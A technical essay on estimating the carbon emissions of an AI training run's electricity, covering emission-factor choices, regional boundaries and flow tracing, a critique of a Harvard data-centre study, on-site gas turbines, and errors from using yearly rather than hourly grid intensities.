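Some factories run their own power plants. Schäfer and colleagues define these auto-producers as plants that supply a single customer and feed nothing into the grid. Including both their emissions and their electricity changes the German factor by less than 1%. Counting only their emissions raises the factor by 10.8% to 14.4%, and counting only their electricity lowers it by 7.1% to 10.5%. Either mistake is easy to make when the emissions data and the generation data come from different agencies. If a data centre runs its own gas turbines, the grid average does not apply to the electricity they supply.

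**Gross generation, net generation and losses.** The remaining choices concern the denominator. Gross generation is everything a plant's generators produce. Net generation excludes the electricity the plant uses itself, and some of it is then lost in storage and in power lines. Each subtraction raises the factor because the same emissions are divided by less electricity. Subtracting all three amounts raises the German factor by roughly 10%, or about 480 tonnes for the example run.

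The size of each step varies between countries. In one of the studies that Schäfer and colleagues reviewed, switching from gross to net generation raised Estonia's factor by 15.4% and left Sweden's unchanged. Another put grid losses at 3.8% in Finland and 15.3% in Serbia. National averages of grid losses may be too high for a large data centre, because large data centres usually connect to high-voltage lines, which lose less than the local wires that serve homes. One estimate for the German high-voltage grid was 2.1%, which would add about 100 tonnes to the example run.

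Storage has a small effect on the average, but its emissions are easy to count twice. A pumped storage plant uses electricity to pump water uphill and recovers most of it by letting the water run back down. The emissions from the electricity it used are already in the total, so only the loss in between should be added. Schäfer and colleagues found one study that assigned pumped storage in Germany an intensity of about 950 g/kWh. Treating that value like the factor for a coal or wind plant makes the grid average too high.

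### A recommended set of choices

Schäfer and colleagues recommend that a factor for a company's electricity use count CO2e over 100 years and the full life cycle. It should divide CHP emissions by exergy, leave out auto-producers, and include imports and all losses up to the customer's connection. They also prefer 15-minute data to a yearly average. With these choices, Germany's average for 2021 was between 430 and 440 g/kWh, or 5,160 to 5,280 tonnes for the example run. About a quarter of the 2,304 versions gave a higher result.

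The case for this set is that it comes closest to the total emissions that the customer's electricity use causes. But it conflicts with how companies currently report, because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol places fuel supply and grid losses in scope 3 and advises against adjusting the factor for trade between countries. A company that used the recommended factor for scope 2 and then reported fuel supply and losses under scope 3 would count them twice. The UK's separate values avoid this because each part can go into its own scope.

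The recommended factor also needs data that many countries do not publish, and Schäfer and colleagues tested it only on Germany. Some of their other recommendations are easier to adopt. They recommend that publishers describe their methods in detail and say which of their factors suits scope 2, and that companies name the factor they used and its source, which many sustainability reports omit. Schäfer and colleagues also call for free access to the data, since the IEA charges for its factors.

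### Why mixing bases misleads

A comparison between two sites is valid only if both factors include the same emissions. A developer choosing between Germany and a second country for the example run could use UBA's life-cycle factor of 432 g/kWh for Germany, which gives 5,184 tonnes. If the developer finds only a combustion factor of 400 g/kWh for CO2 for the second country, the result there is 4,800 tonnes, so the second site appears to emit 384 tonnes less.

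UBA's life-cycle CO2e factor is 17% higher than its combustion factor for CO2. If the same were true of the second country, its life-cycle factor would be about 468 g/kWh and the run would emit about 5,620 tonnes there. The run would then emit over 430 tonnes less in Germany.

The developer can't rely on that 17%, because the difference depends on the grid. A grid that ran only on wind and nuclear power would have a combustion factor of zero but a life-cycle factor of about 12 g/kWh, or 144 tonnes for the example run, and no percentage increase can turn zero into 12. If only a combustion factor is available for one site, it is safer to use combustion factors for both sites and accept that neither includes emissions from fuel supply.

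The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a company used the UBA life-cycle factor in one year and the IEA factor in the next, it would report a cut in emissions of about a third even if its electricity use and supply had not changed. It could remove the false reduction by recalculating the earlier year with the new factor's method, but only if it had recorded which factor it used.

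## Which region should the average cover?

Germany's official factors differ even though they all cover the same country. In a country as large as the United States, the analyst also has to decide which part of the grid to average. Virginia is a good test case. It has 142 of the 403 very large US data centres that a Harvard team studied, and those 142 use about 21 TWh a year, a quarter of the electricity used by all 403 (Dominici, 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*).

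### One site, five boundaries

The national average is the easiest factor to find. EIA's figures give 366 g/kWh for 2023, or 4,392 tonnes for the example run. However, the 48 contiguous states have three separate grids, for the East, the West and most of Texas, with only small links between them. Solar farms in California count towards the national average, although they send almost no power to Virginia.

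Virginia's plants run mainly on gas and nuclear fuel and burn little coal, so EIA's average for the state is well below the nation's. But Virginia uses far more electricity than it generates and buys the rest from other states, whose plants are not counted in its average.

EPA's eGRID divides the country into 27 subregions. Their borders mostly follow the territories of utilities and grid operators, which limits how much power crosses them. Most of Virginia shares a subregion with the Carolinas, which have many nuclear plants. Recent editions of eGRID put this subregion below 300 g/kWh, so the example run would emit less than 3,600 tonnes.

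A balancing authority is the organisation that keeps electricity supply equal to demand within its territory and manages the flow of power to and from its neighbours. Northern Virginia's balancing authority is PJM, whose territory reaches from New Jersey to Illinois. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gives PJM's mix as 45.5% gas, 33.1% nuclear, 13.8% coal and 6.8% renewables. At EIA's emission rate for each fuel, coal adds 145 g and gas 199 g to PJM's average kilowatt-hour. Other fossil fuels bring the total to about 350 g/kWh, or 4,200 tonnes for the example run. PJM's average is higher than the subregion's partly because PJM includes the coal plants of Ohio and West Virginia.

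The smallest boundary is a zone inside a balancing authority such as PJM, where power lines limit how much electricity can move from one part to another. When the lines into northern Virginia are full, additional power must come from plants on the Virginia side. An average over that zone would come closest to the physical supply, but the zone's edges shift as lines fill and empty, and the standard tables of emission factors don't include it.

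The national average gives the highest of these totals for the Virginian site, but it is too low in other places. Newkirk and colleagues used a regional intensity of 428 g/kWh for their hypothetical run in Iowa. Using that figure instead of the national average of 366 g/kWh would add 744 tonnes to the example run.

### Counting imported power

A region's average can cover either the power generated there or the power used there. A production-based factor counts only the emissions of plants inside the region, while a consumption-based factor adds the emissions of imported power and subtracts those of exported power.

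Suppose a region generates 100 MW at 100 g/kWh and imports 50 MW at 700 g/kWh. In one hour:

- Local plants generate 100 MWh and emit 10 tonnes.
- The imported 50 MWh causes 35 tonnes in the neighbouring region.
- Production-based factor: 10 tonnes ÷ 100 MWh = 100 g/kWh
- Consumption-based factor: 45 tonnes ÷ 150 MWh = 300 g/kWh

The example run would emit 1,200 tonnes according to the production-based factor and 3,600 according to the consumption-based one. The gap depends on how much power the region imports and how different that power is:

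**consumption-based factor = local factor + import share × (import factor − local factor)**

Here imports make up a third of the supply and emit 600 g/kWh more than local power, so they raise the factor by 200 g/kWh. If they made up only a tenth, the factor would be 160 g/kWh and the run would emit 1,920 tonnes. Imports can also lower a factor. A region that generates 100 MW at 700 g/kWh and imports 50 MW at 100 g/kWh has a consumption-based factor of 500 g/kWh.

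Exporting power doesn't change a region's emission factor, as long as the exported power has the same mix as the power the region keeps. It does reduce the emissions assigned to the region's own customers. Across a whole grid, production-based and consumption-based accounts add up to the same total but divide it differently.

The factors from Ember and eGRID are production-based. WattTime, a nonprofit that publishes grid emissions data, has used a consumption-based average since a revision dated April 2026, according to its *Average CO2*. It quotes the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's scope 2 guidance, under which a factor "should reflect net physical energy imports/exports across the grid boundary". But Schäfer and colleagues understood the Protocol to advise against adjusting for trade between countries. Companies that follow the Protocol can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to include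 imports.

### Flow tracing

The calculation above takes the intensity of the imported power as known. In practice the neighbour may import power too, possibly from a region that buys from the first one. The factors then depend on each other, and the analyst has to find them all at once. Flow tracing does this with one balance equation for each region:

**factor × (own generation + imports) = emissions of own plants + sum of (each import × the seller's factor)**

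The left side is the emissions in all the power available in the region, and the right side is where those emissions came from. Suppose regions A, B and C each generate 100 MWh in an hour and use 100 MWh. A also sends 100 MWh to B, B sends 100 MWh to C, and C sends 100 MWh to A. B's plants emit 700 g/kWh, while those in A and C emit nothing. Each region has 200 MWh available, half of it imported, so the equations are:

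- A = ½ × 0 + ½ × C
- B = ½ × 700 + ½ × A
- C = ½ × 0 + ½ × B

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives B = 350 + B ÷ 8, so B is 400 g/kWh, C is 200 g/kWh and A is 100 g/kWh.

| Region | Production-based factor (g/kWh) | Consumption-based factor (g/kWh) | Example run, production-based (tonnes) | Example run, consumption-based (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 |
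| B | 700 | 400 | 8,400 | 4,800 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2,400 |

B's plants emit 70 tonnes in the hour, of which the customers of A, B and C account for 10, 40 and 20 tonnes. Each region imports exactly as much as it exports, so correcting only for net trade would leave all three production-based factors unchanged.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that imported and local power mix completely inside each region, so that every customer and every outgoing line gets the same blend. In the example, A receives power from C and sends the same amount to B. If most of it only passed through on a high-voltage line, A's customers would use mostly local power. Nobody can check how much passed through, because electricity can't be labeled. Small errors in the reported flows can also sometimes cause large errors in the factors.

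De Chalendar and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking emissions in the US electricity system*, applied this kind of accounting to the 66 balancing authorities of the continental United States. They adapted the input-output model, which economists use to follow goods through industries that buy from one another. Using public data, they calculated the emissions in each authority's electricity production, trade and consumption for every hour of 2016. They concluded that where and when electricity is used both matter when estimating emissions.

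The distinction affects policy in California, for example, which aims for carbon-free electricity by 2045 and could get there partly by importing clean power. In Stanford News' *Tracking power plant emissions in real time*, Sally Benson, who co-wrote the study, said that the state's grid operator would then have to monitor the grid continuously to know whether the power it buys is clean. De Chalendar argued that states should take responsibility for the emissions of the electricity they import. A production-based factor instead assigns those emissions to the state where the power plant stands.

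Tranberg and colleagues found similar effects in Europe. *Controlling electricity storage to balance electricity costs and greenhouse gas emissions* describes how they traced electricity flows through the European market and found significant gaps between production-based and consumption-based emissions, particularly in countries with an uneven balance of renewable and other plants.

Batteries and pumped storage complicate the equations because they deliver power that other plants generated earlier. WattTime counts a battery as demand when it charges and as a power source when it discharges. It assigns the discharged power the region's average carbon intensity during the previous year's charging hours. A battery that charges on midday solar power therefore gets a lower carbon intensity than one that charges at night on a coal-heavy grid.

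### How small should the region be?

One argument for a large region is based on the physics of the grid. All the large generators on a synchronised alternating-current network turn in step, so when a data centre in Virginia starts a training run, generators across the whole eastern network slow very slightly, and automatic controls from Florida to Canada respond. No one can say which plant serves which customer, so on this view the whole network is the only region with a physical basis, and any smaller one is arbitrary.

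But generators that turn in step cannot necessarily deliver power to every customer, because transmission lines have limited capacity. Operators regularly have to run expensive plants near a city because cheaper power can't get there. Suppose a balancing authority has a western zone that generates 1,000 MW at 100 g/kWh and an eastern zone that generates 1,000 MW at 700 g/kWh. Customers use 500 MW in the west and 1,500 MW in the east, so the line between the zones carries 500 MW eastwards.

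- Average for the whole authority: (1,000 × 100 + 1,000 × 700) ÷ 2,000 = 400 g/kWh
- Western zone: 100 g/kWh
- Eastern zone, with imports: (1,000 × 700 + 500 × 100) ÷ 1,500 = 500 g/kWh
- Eastern zone, without imports: 700 g/kWh

The single average gives an estimate of 4,800 tonnes for the example run in either zone. Zonal factors that include imports give 1,200 tonnes in the west and 6,000 in the east, so the single average overestimates emissions by 3,600 tonnes at the western site and underestimates them by 1,200 tonnes at the eastern one.

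The eastern zone's production-based factor gives 8,400 tonnes, which is 2,400 too high. For a site there, switching to the smaller region without counting imports would double the size of the error. A production-based factor can be badly wrong for a small region because a larger share of its electricity usually crosses the border, but it may be adequate for a large balancing authority that trades little. WattTime gives the Philippines as a case where production-based and consumption-based factors are about the same, because the grid has little storage and no trade.

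Nobody can match plants to customers, as the argument from physics holds, but flow tracing needs only the measured flows between regions. Where data on those flows exist, averaging over a balancing authority and tracing its imports gives a better estimate than averaging over a state or the whole nation. Where the data are missing, a larger region with little trade is the safer choice. A developer with several sites should use the same type of boundary for all of them. Otherwise it could pick whichever boundary gives the lowest estimate at each site, such as the subregion for Virginia and the national average for Iowa.

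### The Harvard study of 403 data centres

If developers built data centres mostly in places with dirty grids, the national average would understate the emissions of AI training in general. Several versions of the Harvard study have examined whether they do, and the answer changed completely in 2026.

The team started with 675 large US data centres from a commercial database. It used satellite images and building outlines to confirm the size of 403 of them, and estimated each site's electricity use from its power capacity. It then matched each site to its balancing authority and assumed that every power plant in the authority's territory supplied the site in proportion to the plant's yearly generation, so a plant that generated 10% of the region's electricity supplied 10% of the data centre's.

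The three-plant region from the previous section illustrates the effect of this assumption. Coal supplied 50% of its electricity, gas 7.5% and wind 42.5%. A data centre that uses 100 MWh there gets 50 MWh from coal, which emits 50 tonnes, and 7.5 MWh from gas, which emits 2.5 tonnes. The total is 52.5 tonnes, or 525 g/kWh, the same as the region's ordinary average. The plant-by-plant method shows which fuels supply a site, but it gives the same carbon intensity as a production-based yearly factor for the balancing authority and does not count imports from other authorities.

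The group's first study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), covered 2,132 data centres of all sizes and put their carbon intensity 48% above the national average. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, a February 2026 manuscript by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, put the carbon intensity of the 403 large sites 52% above the average. A revised version followed in June, and *Nature Sustainability* published the final study in November.

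| Version | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes of CO2) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Compared with a national average of about 370 | Example run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 94 | 52 | 561 | 52% above | 6,730 |
| June 2026 | 82 | 45 | 545 | 48% above | 6,540 |
| November 2026 | 82 | 25.7 | 313 | 15% below | 3,760 |

The 313 g/kWh comes from dividing the 25.7 million tonnes that Dominici reports by the 82 TWh in CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some states*. In June, Guidi and colleagues put 90% of the sites' electricity demand in balancing authorities dirtier than the national average, but the published share is about a quarter.

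Neither the electricity estimate nor the fuel mix can explain the change. In both the June and November versions, gas supplies about 38% of the electricity and coal 15%. At EIA's emissions per kilowatt-hour for each fuel, those shares give about 327 g/kWh, which is close to the published figure and far from 545. The June result for PJM has the same problem, since it is 536 g/kWh but the fuel mix implies 350. Oregon's 440 g/kWh is also hard to explain, because dams supply much of the state's power.

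The most likely cause is that Guidi and colleagues divided emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone, leaving out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power. Their label for PJM's 536 g/kWh, a "combustion" intensity, suggests this. Fossil fuels supplied 53.9% of the electricity, and 53.9% of 545 is 294 g/kWh, within about 6% of the published result. Dividing by the wrong total would add roughly 2,800 tonnes to the estimate for the example run.

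The comparison with the national average also mixes two kinds of factor. Guidi and colleagues took their national figure of 370 g/kWh from Our World in Data, which republishes Ember's life-cycle figures, while their own calculation covers only the CO2 from power plants. The data centres' intensity is only about 8% below the eGRID national average of 341 g/kWh for 2024, so large US data centres as a group seem to use power that is about average or slightly cleaner. Using the national factor for a single site can still cause a large error, since Dominici reports that the carbon intensity of the data centres' electricity was over twice as high in Wyoming as in Oregon.

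The team's estimates of electricity use are much less certain than the fuel mix. The team assumed that sites draw between 48% and 70% of their capacity on average, which gives 68 to 99 TWh of electricity use and 21 to 31 million tonnes of emissions. This uncertainty hardly affects the carbon intensity, because emissions rise in proportion to electricity use.

### When the power comes from the site itself

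Some developers install gas turbines at their data centres because a new grid connection can take years, and no grid average applies to the electricity these turbines generate. In July 2025, for example, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, issued a permit for 15 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre where xAI trains its Grok models. Feldscher (2026) reports in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* that the large AI data centres now under construction in the United States could emit hundreds of millions of tons of greenhouse gases in the coming years.

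The analyst can calculate these emissions directly from the gas the turbines burn. Gas emits about 180 kg of CO2 per MWh of heat, so the carbon intensity depends on how much of the heat becomes electricity:

**carbon intensity = 180 kg/MWh ÷ efficiency**

A simple turbine that converts 36% of the heat emits 500 g/kWh. A plant that also uses the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine can reach 60%, which lowers emissions to 300 g/kWh. If the example run got all its electricity from the site, it would emit 6,000 tonnes with the simple turbine and 3,600 tonnes with the more efficient plant.

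On-site generation also moves emissions between the scopes of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. If the company that runs the data centre also owns or controls the turbines, their emissions belong in its scope 1, and its scope 2 covers only the power it still buys. A company that switched entirely from a 400 g/kWh grid to simple turbines would cut its scope 2 emissions for the example run from 4,800 tonnes to zero, but its total emissions would rise to 6,000 tonnes. If another company owns and runs the turbines and sells the electricity to the data centre, the emissions stay in the data centre's scope 2 and should be calculated with the turbines' emission factor. In both cases, the emissions remain in scope 3 for a developer that rents the servers.

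Outsiders can easily miss this power. Guidi and colleagues note that eGRID may not fully cover plants behind the meter, which supply a site without going through the grid. Their method also assumes the grid supplies all of a site's electricity. If turbines emitting 500 g/kWh supply 40% of the example run and a 400 g/kWh grid supplies the rest, the turbines' 4,800 MWh causes 2,400 tonnes of scope 1 emissions and the grid's 7,200 MWh causes 2,880 tonnes of scope 2. The total is 5,280 tonnes, 480 more than an outsider would get by applying the grid factor to the whole run.

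## How much error comes from ignoring the hour of use?

A yearly average factor assigns the same carbon intensity to every kilowatt-hour, even when it covers the right region and includes imports. But the plants running on a grid change from hour to hour, so electricity used on a sunny afternoon can cause far less carbon than the same amount used after dark. The size of the error depends on how a user's consumption lines up with those changes. It is within about 5% for most buildings, but much larger on some grids.

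### How intensity moves through the day and the year

On a grid with a lot of solar power, carbon intensity usually falls during the morning, stays low around midday and rises in the evening, when other plants take over. Wind output depends more on the weather than on the time of day, although in some regions the wind is stronger at night. Demand also matters, because on a hot afternoon operators start plants that they leave off for most of the year, and these usually burn fossil fuels.

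The carbon intensity of the grids in Austria, Belgium, Great Britain and California varied by a factor of 2.7 to 5.9 in 2025. In the five-minute readings used by Zhang and colleagues, each grid had the lowest intensity of the four between 13% and 32% of the time, so none was reliably the cleanest.

The ratio of highest to lowest carbon intensity overstates the problem because the extremes may last only a few hours. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) better describes a typical hour. *Hourly Accounting of Carbon Emissions from Electricity Consumption* (Miller, Novan and Jenn, 2022) put it at 31% over a year in California. Within a single hour it averaged only 2.4%, so hourly values capture nearly all of the variation.

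Intensity also changes with the seasons. In New York, Miller and colleagues found that it peaks in summer and, within each day, during daylight hours.

The daily pattern of carbon intensity can change within a couple of years. EIA's *Solar generation in CAISO surpassed natural gas* reports that solar farms on California's main grid generated more electricity than gas plants in the first five months of 2026, and that gas output was 60% lower than in the same months of 2024. Batteries now carry some of the midday solar power into the evening. On 16 May 2026 they supplied 20% of demand from about 7 to 11 p.m., while gas never supplied more than 3%, according to the energy research institute IEEFA. That evening was probably one of the state's cleanest, though evenings used to be among the dirtiest hours of the day there.

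### Deriving the error

The true emissions of a training run are the sum, over all its hours, of the energy it used in each hour multiplied by the grid's intensity in that hour:

**true emissions = sum of (energy used in the hour × intensity in the hour)**

A yearly average comes from a different sum, in which an hour with twice as much generation counts twice as much:

**published average = sum of (generation × intensity) ÷ sum of generation**

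Providers of hourly data also weight each hour by electricity use when they combine hours into longer periods. *Historical aggregates*, a guide from the data company Electricity Maps (then called electricityMap), gives an example of three hours at 100, 200 and 50 g/kWh, in which customers used 100, 150 and 200 MWh. The plain average is 116.7 g/kWh, but the average weighted by use is 111.1 g/kWh, because customers used the most electricity in the cleanest hour.

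The gap between a weighted and a plain average depends on the covariance of the two quantities, written Cov. To calculate it, take each hour's generation minus the average generation, multiply it by that hour's intensity minus the average intensity, and average the products over all the hours. The result is positive if the grid tends to be dirtiest when it generates most, and negative if it tends to be cleanest then. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

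**published average = mean intensity + Cov(generation, intensity) ÷ mean generation**

The same rule applies to the run, whose hourly energy use is its load:

**true emissions = total energy × [mean intensity + Cov(load, intensity) ÷ mean load]**

An analyst who uses the yearly average multiplies the run's total energy by the published value. Subtracting the true emissions from that estimate cancels the mean intensity and leaves the error:

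**overstatement = total energy × [Cov(generation, intensity) ÷ mean generation − Cov(load, intensity) ÷ mean load]**

A negative result means the yearly average gives too low a figure. The formula assumes that the run and the average cover the same hours. Using an average for other dates adds another error.

The formula implies that the yearly average is wrong even for a training run that draws constant power around the clock, unless the grid's generation and carbon intensity happen to be uncorrelated. A constant load has zero covariance with intensity, but the covariance of generation and intensity remains. The yearly average is always right for a load that rises and falls in proportion to the grid's generation, and is right for other loads only by coincidence.

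### The example run on a two-level grid

Suppose a grid's carbon intensity is 200 g/kWh in half of its hours and 600 g/kWh in the other half. Demand is higher in the dirty hours, so generation is 0.8 units in a clean hour and 1.2 units in a dirty one.

- Mean intensity: (200 + 600) ÷ 2 = 400 g/kWh
- Published average: (0.8 × 200 + 1.2 × 600) ÷ (0.8 + 1.2) = 440 g/kWh

The extra 40 g/kWh comes from the covariance between generation and intensity. Generation is 0.2 below its mean when intensity is 200 g/kWh below its mean, and 0.2 above when intensity is 200 g/kWh above. The product of the two deviations is 40 in both cases, so the covariance is 40. Dividing it by the mean generation of 1 gives 40 g/kWh.

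At the published average, the example run's 12,000 MWh comes to 5,280 tonnes regardless of when the run uses the energy, but the true total depends on the share used in clean hours.

| Load | Energy in clean hours | True intensity (g/kWh) | True emissions (tonnes) | Error of the yearly average (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in dirty hours | 25% | 500 | 6,000 | −720 |
| Same shape as the grid's generation | 40% | 440 | 5,280 | 0 |
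| Constant | 50% | 400 | 4,800 | +480 |
| Mostly in clean hours | 75% | 300 | 3,600 | +1,680 |

For a constant load, the yearly average is 10% too high. It would be too low if the grid generated more in its clean hours, as a sunny region might at midday. If the grid generated 1.2 units in a clean hour and 0.8 in a dirty one, the published average would be 360 g/kWh. The estimate for the constant load would then fall to 4,320 tonnes, while its actual emissions would still be 4,800 tonnes.

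### How large is the error for a constant load?

The relative error for a constant load is the product of three numbers:

**relative error = correlation of generation and intensity × coefficient of variation of generation × coefficient of variation of intensity**

The correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. On the two-level grid, the correlation is 1, generation varies by 20% and intensity by 50%, and multiplying the three gives the 10% error. If California's generation also varied by 20% around its mean, the 31% variation in its intensity would limit the error to about 6% in either direction, or roughly 300 tonnes on a run that causes 4,800 tonnes of emissions. The true error would be smaller because real grids are less regular, which makes the correlation weaker than 1.

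Even with a constant computing load, a data centre's total load varies slightly because its PUE rises in hot weather. Suppose the example run's PUE is 1.3 in the hotter half of the hours and 1.1 in the cooler half, averaging 1.2. If the hot hours are the dirty ones on the two-level grid, the run causes 5,000 tonnes of emissions. If they are the clean ones, because sunny weather both heats the building and increases solar output, it causes 4,600 tonnes. Both figures are about 4% away from the 4,800 tonnes for a constant load.

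Measurements of real data centres show errors of similar size. Among the metered California customers that Miller and colleagues studied, the yearly average overstated data centres' emissions by between 0.5% and 8%. With errors in that range, if a yearly average gave 4,800 tonnes for the example run, the true figure would be between about 4,440 and 4,780 tonnes. Most of these data centres probably used somewhat more power during the day, when California's grid is cleanest. Errors were much closer to zero for industrial plants that run around the clock, such as oil refineries.

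### Errors across the United States

In the main, nationwide part of their study, Miller and colleagues sampled 112,717 load profiles from a government dataset of simulated homes and commercial buildings, which its makers had checked against real meter readings. They combined the profiles with hourly carbon intensities for 52 grid regions in 2019, accounting for imported electricity. For each building, they calculated a year's emissions with the hourly intensities and again with the yearly average, then expressed the difference as a percentage of the hourly result.

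Most errors fell within ±5%, and their size depended mainly on the grid. In a part of Florida that gets most of its power from gas, intensity hardly changed and every building's error was within ±0.7%. In New York, yearly averages understated the emissions of commercial buildings by up to 7%, because their demand peaks on summer days, when intensity is also high. In some regions the average understated the emissions of homes and overstated those of offices, because the two use power at different hours.

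In the study, the error in the yearly average ranges from 29% too low to 182% too high. Both extremes come from two regions that the main chart leaves out, according to its caption. The results section gives a range from 22% too low to 33% too high, which can only describe the other 50 regions. The abstract gives a maximum error of 35%.

| Range of error | What it covers | Estimate for a run that truly causes 4,800 tonnes |
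|---|---|---|
| −5% to +5% | most buildings | 4,560 to 5,040 |
| −22% to +33% | all buildings outside the two regions | 3,744 to 6,384 |
| −29% to +182% | the two regions missing from the chart | 3,408 to 13,536 |

Later summaries have made the range look even narrower. In a comment on a United Nations draft rule for carbon credits, Talyan and Hewlett (2026), of the Gold Standard Foundation, which certifies carbon credits, cite the study as proof that the error is "bounded between ±5% and 15%" and use this to support a flat 10% deduction for projects without hourly data. But Miller and colleagues set no such bound. Errors for some types of user in California also exceeded 15%, and were around ±30% for farms that pump water seasonally.

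The study's figures need one adjustment before they apply to a training run. Miller and colleagues' formula for the error contains only the covariance of the load with intensity, which is correct when the yearly average is a plain average over hours. With such an average, a constant load has no error. The factors that most analysts use, such as eGRID's, weight each hour by generation, so the error for a constant load includes the generation term. The study therefore tests the effect of a load's shape well, but it provides little evidence of how wrong a published factor is for a constant load.

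### Errors in other countries

Schäfer and colleagues made a similar comparison for a battery research factory in Braunschweig, Germany. They multiplied the factory's 2021 electricity use by the yearly average German factor and got 184.2 tonnes. When they repeated the calculation for each 15-minute interval, they got 177.2 tonnes. The yearly method was 4% too high, probably because the factory used more power during the day, when German solar panels were producing.

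Earlier studies of single buildings mostly found errors of a few per cent, but in Miller and colleagues' list, the yearly average understated the emissions of a house in the French Alps by 26%. A house uses more electricity for heating and lighting in winter, when France burns more gas to meet demand, so its load and the grid's carbon intensity rise together. Schäfer and colleagues list a French result of +36%, which probably comes from the same house. An hourly result 36% above the yearly one is the same as a yearly result 26% below the hourly one, so comparisons between papers have to allow for the choice of baseline.

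A large percentage effect can also amount to a small number of tonnes. The largest effect that Schäfer and colleagues found in earlier research was +69%, in Switzerland, which adds 290 tonnes to the 420 that the example run would emit at the Swiss average. The effect in the United Kingdom was only +4.2%, but it adds about 200 tonnes to a run that emits 4,800.

Errors will probably grow as grids add wind and solar power, because intensity will vary more. One study on Miller and colleagues' list simulated a German home and found that ignoring the hour of use understated emissions by 4.2% with the 2017 grid and by 17.9% with the grid expected in 2050. Batteries, however, make intensity vary less by moving clean power into dirty hours. California's experience since 2024 suggests that batteries can flatten the evening peak quickly, and Miller and colleagues' data predate nearly all of the state's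 battery capacity.

### Cheaper substitutes for hourly factors

An hourly calculation for one year needs 8,760 carbon intensities and as many energy readings. Several other sets of intensities are smaller than this but more detailed than a single yearly value.

| Set of factors | Values per year | Changes in intensity that it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | none |
| Seasonal | 4 | between seasons |
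| Monthly | 12 | between months |
| Time of day | 24 | over an average day |
| Season-hour | 96 | over an average day in each season |
| Month-hour | 288 | over an average day in each month |
| Hourly | 8,760 | all of these, and the weather |

Monthly factors are convenient because most customers get a monthly electricity bill. Miller and colleagues found that monthly factors cut the error for homes by more than half on average but made no substantial difference for commercial buildings. For about a quarter of all buildings, using them left the error unchanged or made it worse. Monthly factors can fail to help because they average day and night together. If the two-level grid's clean hours come during the day and its dirty hours at night, every month has the same average of 440 g/kWh, so twelve monthly factors give the same wrong answer as one yearly factor.

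Month-hour factors substantially reduced the error for every type of building. Zou, Raftery and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Temporal resolution matters*, using measured data rather than simulations. They applied yearly, seasonal, time-of-day, season-hour and month-hour factors to the metered consumption of more than 600 commercial buildings in 18 US grid regions, and compared the results with those from hourly factors. Season-hour and month-hour factors typically had median errors below 10%. They found yearly and seasonal averages unreliable and advised against using them to check whether a building has reached net zero.

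With yearly or seasonal averages, adding on-site solar panels could raise the median error to about 15% for the building's own emissions. For the emissions avoided by exporting surplus power, the error could exceed 100%. A building with panels buys little from the grid at midday and exports power then, so both its purchases and its exports fall in hours when the grid's carbon intensity is far from average. A data centre with a large solar farm on its own land would have the same problem.

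Miller and colleagues found that most errors from yearly averages were within 5%. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the two measure error differently and study different buildings, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Both find that a set of factors is good enough only if it follows the time of day as well as the season.

Month-hour factors can be inaccurate on windy grids because they average windy and still nights together. Suppose that at 3 a.m. in March a grid emits 200 g/kWh on windy nights and 600 g/kWh on still ones, and half the nights are windy. The month-hour factor is then 400 g/kWh. Actual emissions are half the estimate for a job that runs only on windy nights, and 50% above the estimate for a job that runs only on still nights.

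They also save less work than they seem to, as Miller and colleagues note, because the user still needs hourly readings of energy use. This is less of a problem for a training run, because the developer has the power readings, and a run at constant power hardly needs them. The example run uses 9.6 MWh in each of its 1,250 hours, so its emissions are 9.6 MWh multiplied by the sum of the 1,250 hourly intensities. This equals the total energy multiplied by the plain average of the intensity over the run. Anyone who knows the start and end times and the total energy can do this calculation with public hourly data.

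Talyan and Hewlett estimate that fewer than 15% of countries publish machine-readable hourly data. They list India and China among the countries where hourly records exist but are restricted, sold or published only as documents. Outsiders estimating the emissions of a run there may have to use a yearly or monthly average.

### No credit for moving work to cleaner hours

Some computing work can wait, and carbon-aware scheduling runs it when or where the grid is cleaner. A yearly average hides any benefit from changing the hour, because it gives the same emissions for every schedule that uses the same energy in the same region.

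Suppose the developer of the example run pauses it for two thirds of the dirty hours on the two-level grid. The run then takes 1,875 hours instead of 1,250 and uses 75% of its energy in clean hours. Its true emissions fall from 4,800 tonnes to 3,600. The yearly average gives 5,280 tonnes for both schedules.

But paused servers still use electricity. If each one idles at 1.86 kW, as the H100 server at Brookhaven did, the 1,000 servers use about 1,395 MWh during 625 hours of pauses, after applying the PUE. All of this energy is used in dirty hours, so it causes 837 tonnes of emissions. That raises the true total to 4,437 tonnes and reduces the saving from 1,200 tonnes to 363. At the yearly average, the idle energy adds 614 tonnes, which raises the estimate from 5,280 tonnes to 5,894. The developer would have cut its real emissions by 8% but would have to report a 12% increase.

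Simulations suggest that delaying tasks usually saves little carbon. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) simulated three data centre workloads with carbon intensity data from 158 regions and allowed tasks to wait up to 24 hours. Waiting cut operational carbon by an average of 2.06%, 0.74% and 2.85% for the three workloads, and by more than 5% in the best cases. Earlier research reported savings of up to 40%, partly because it counted only the energy used by tasks, not by idle machines. *CATS* (2026), another simulation, found that delaying tasks saved about 2%, while moving them between four regions saved 27.5%.

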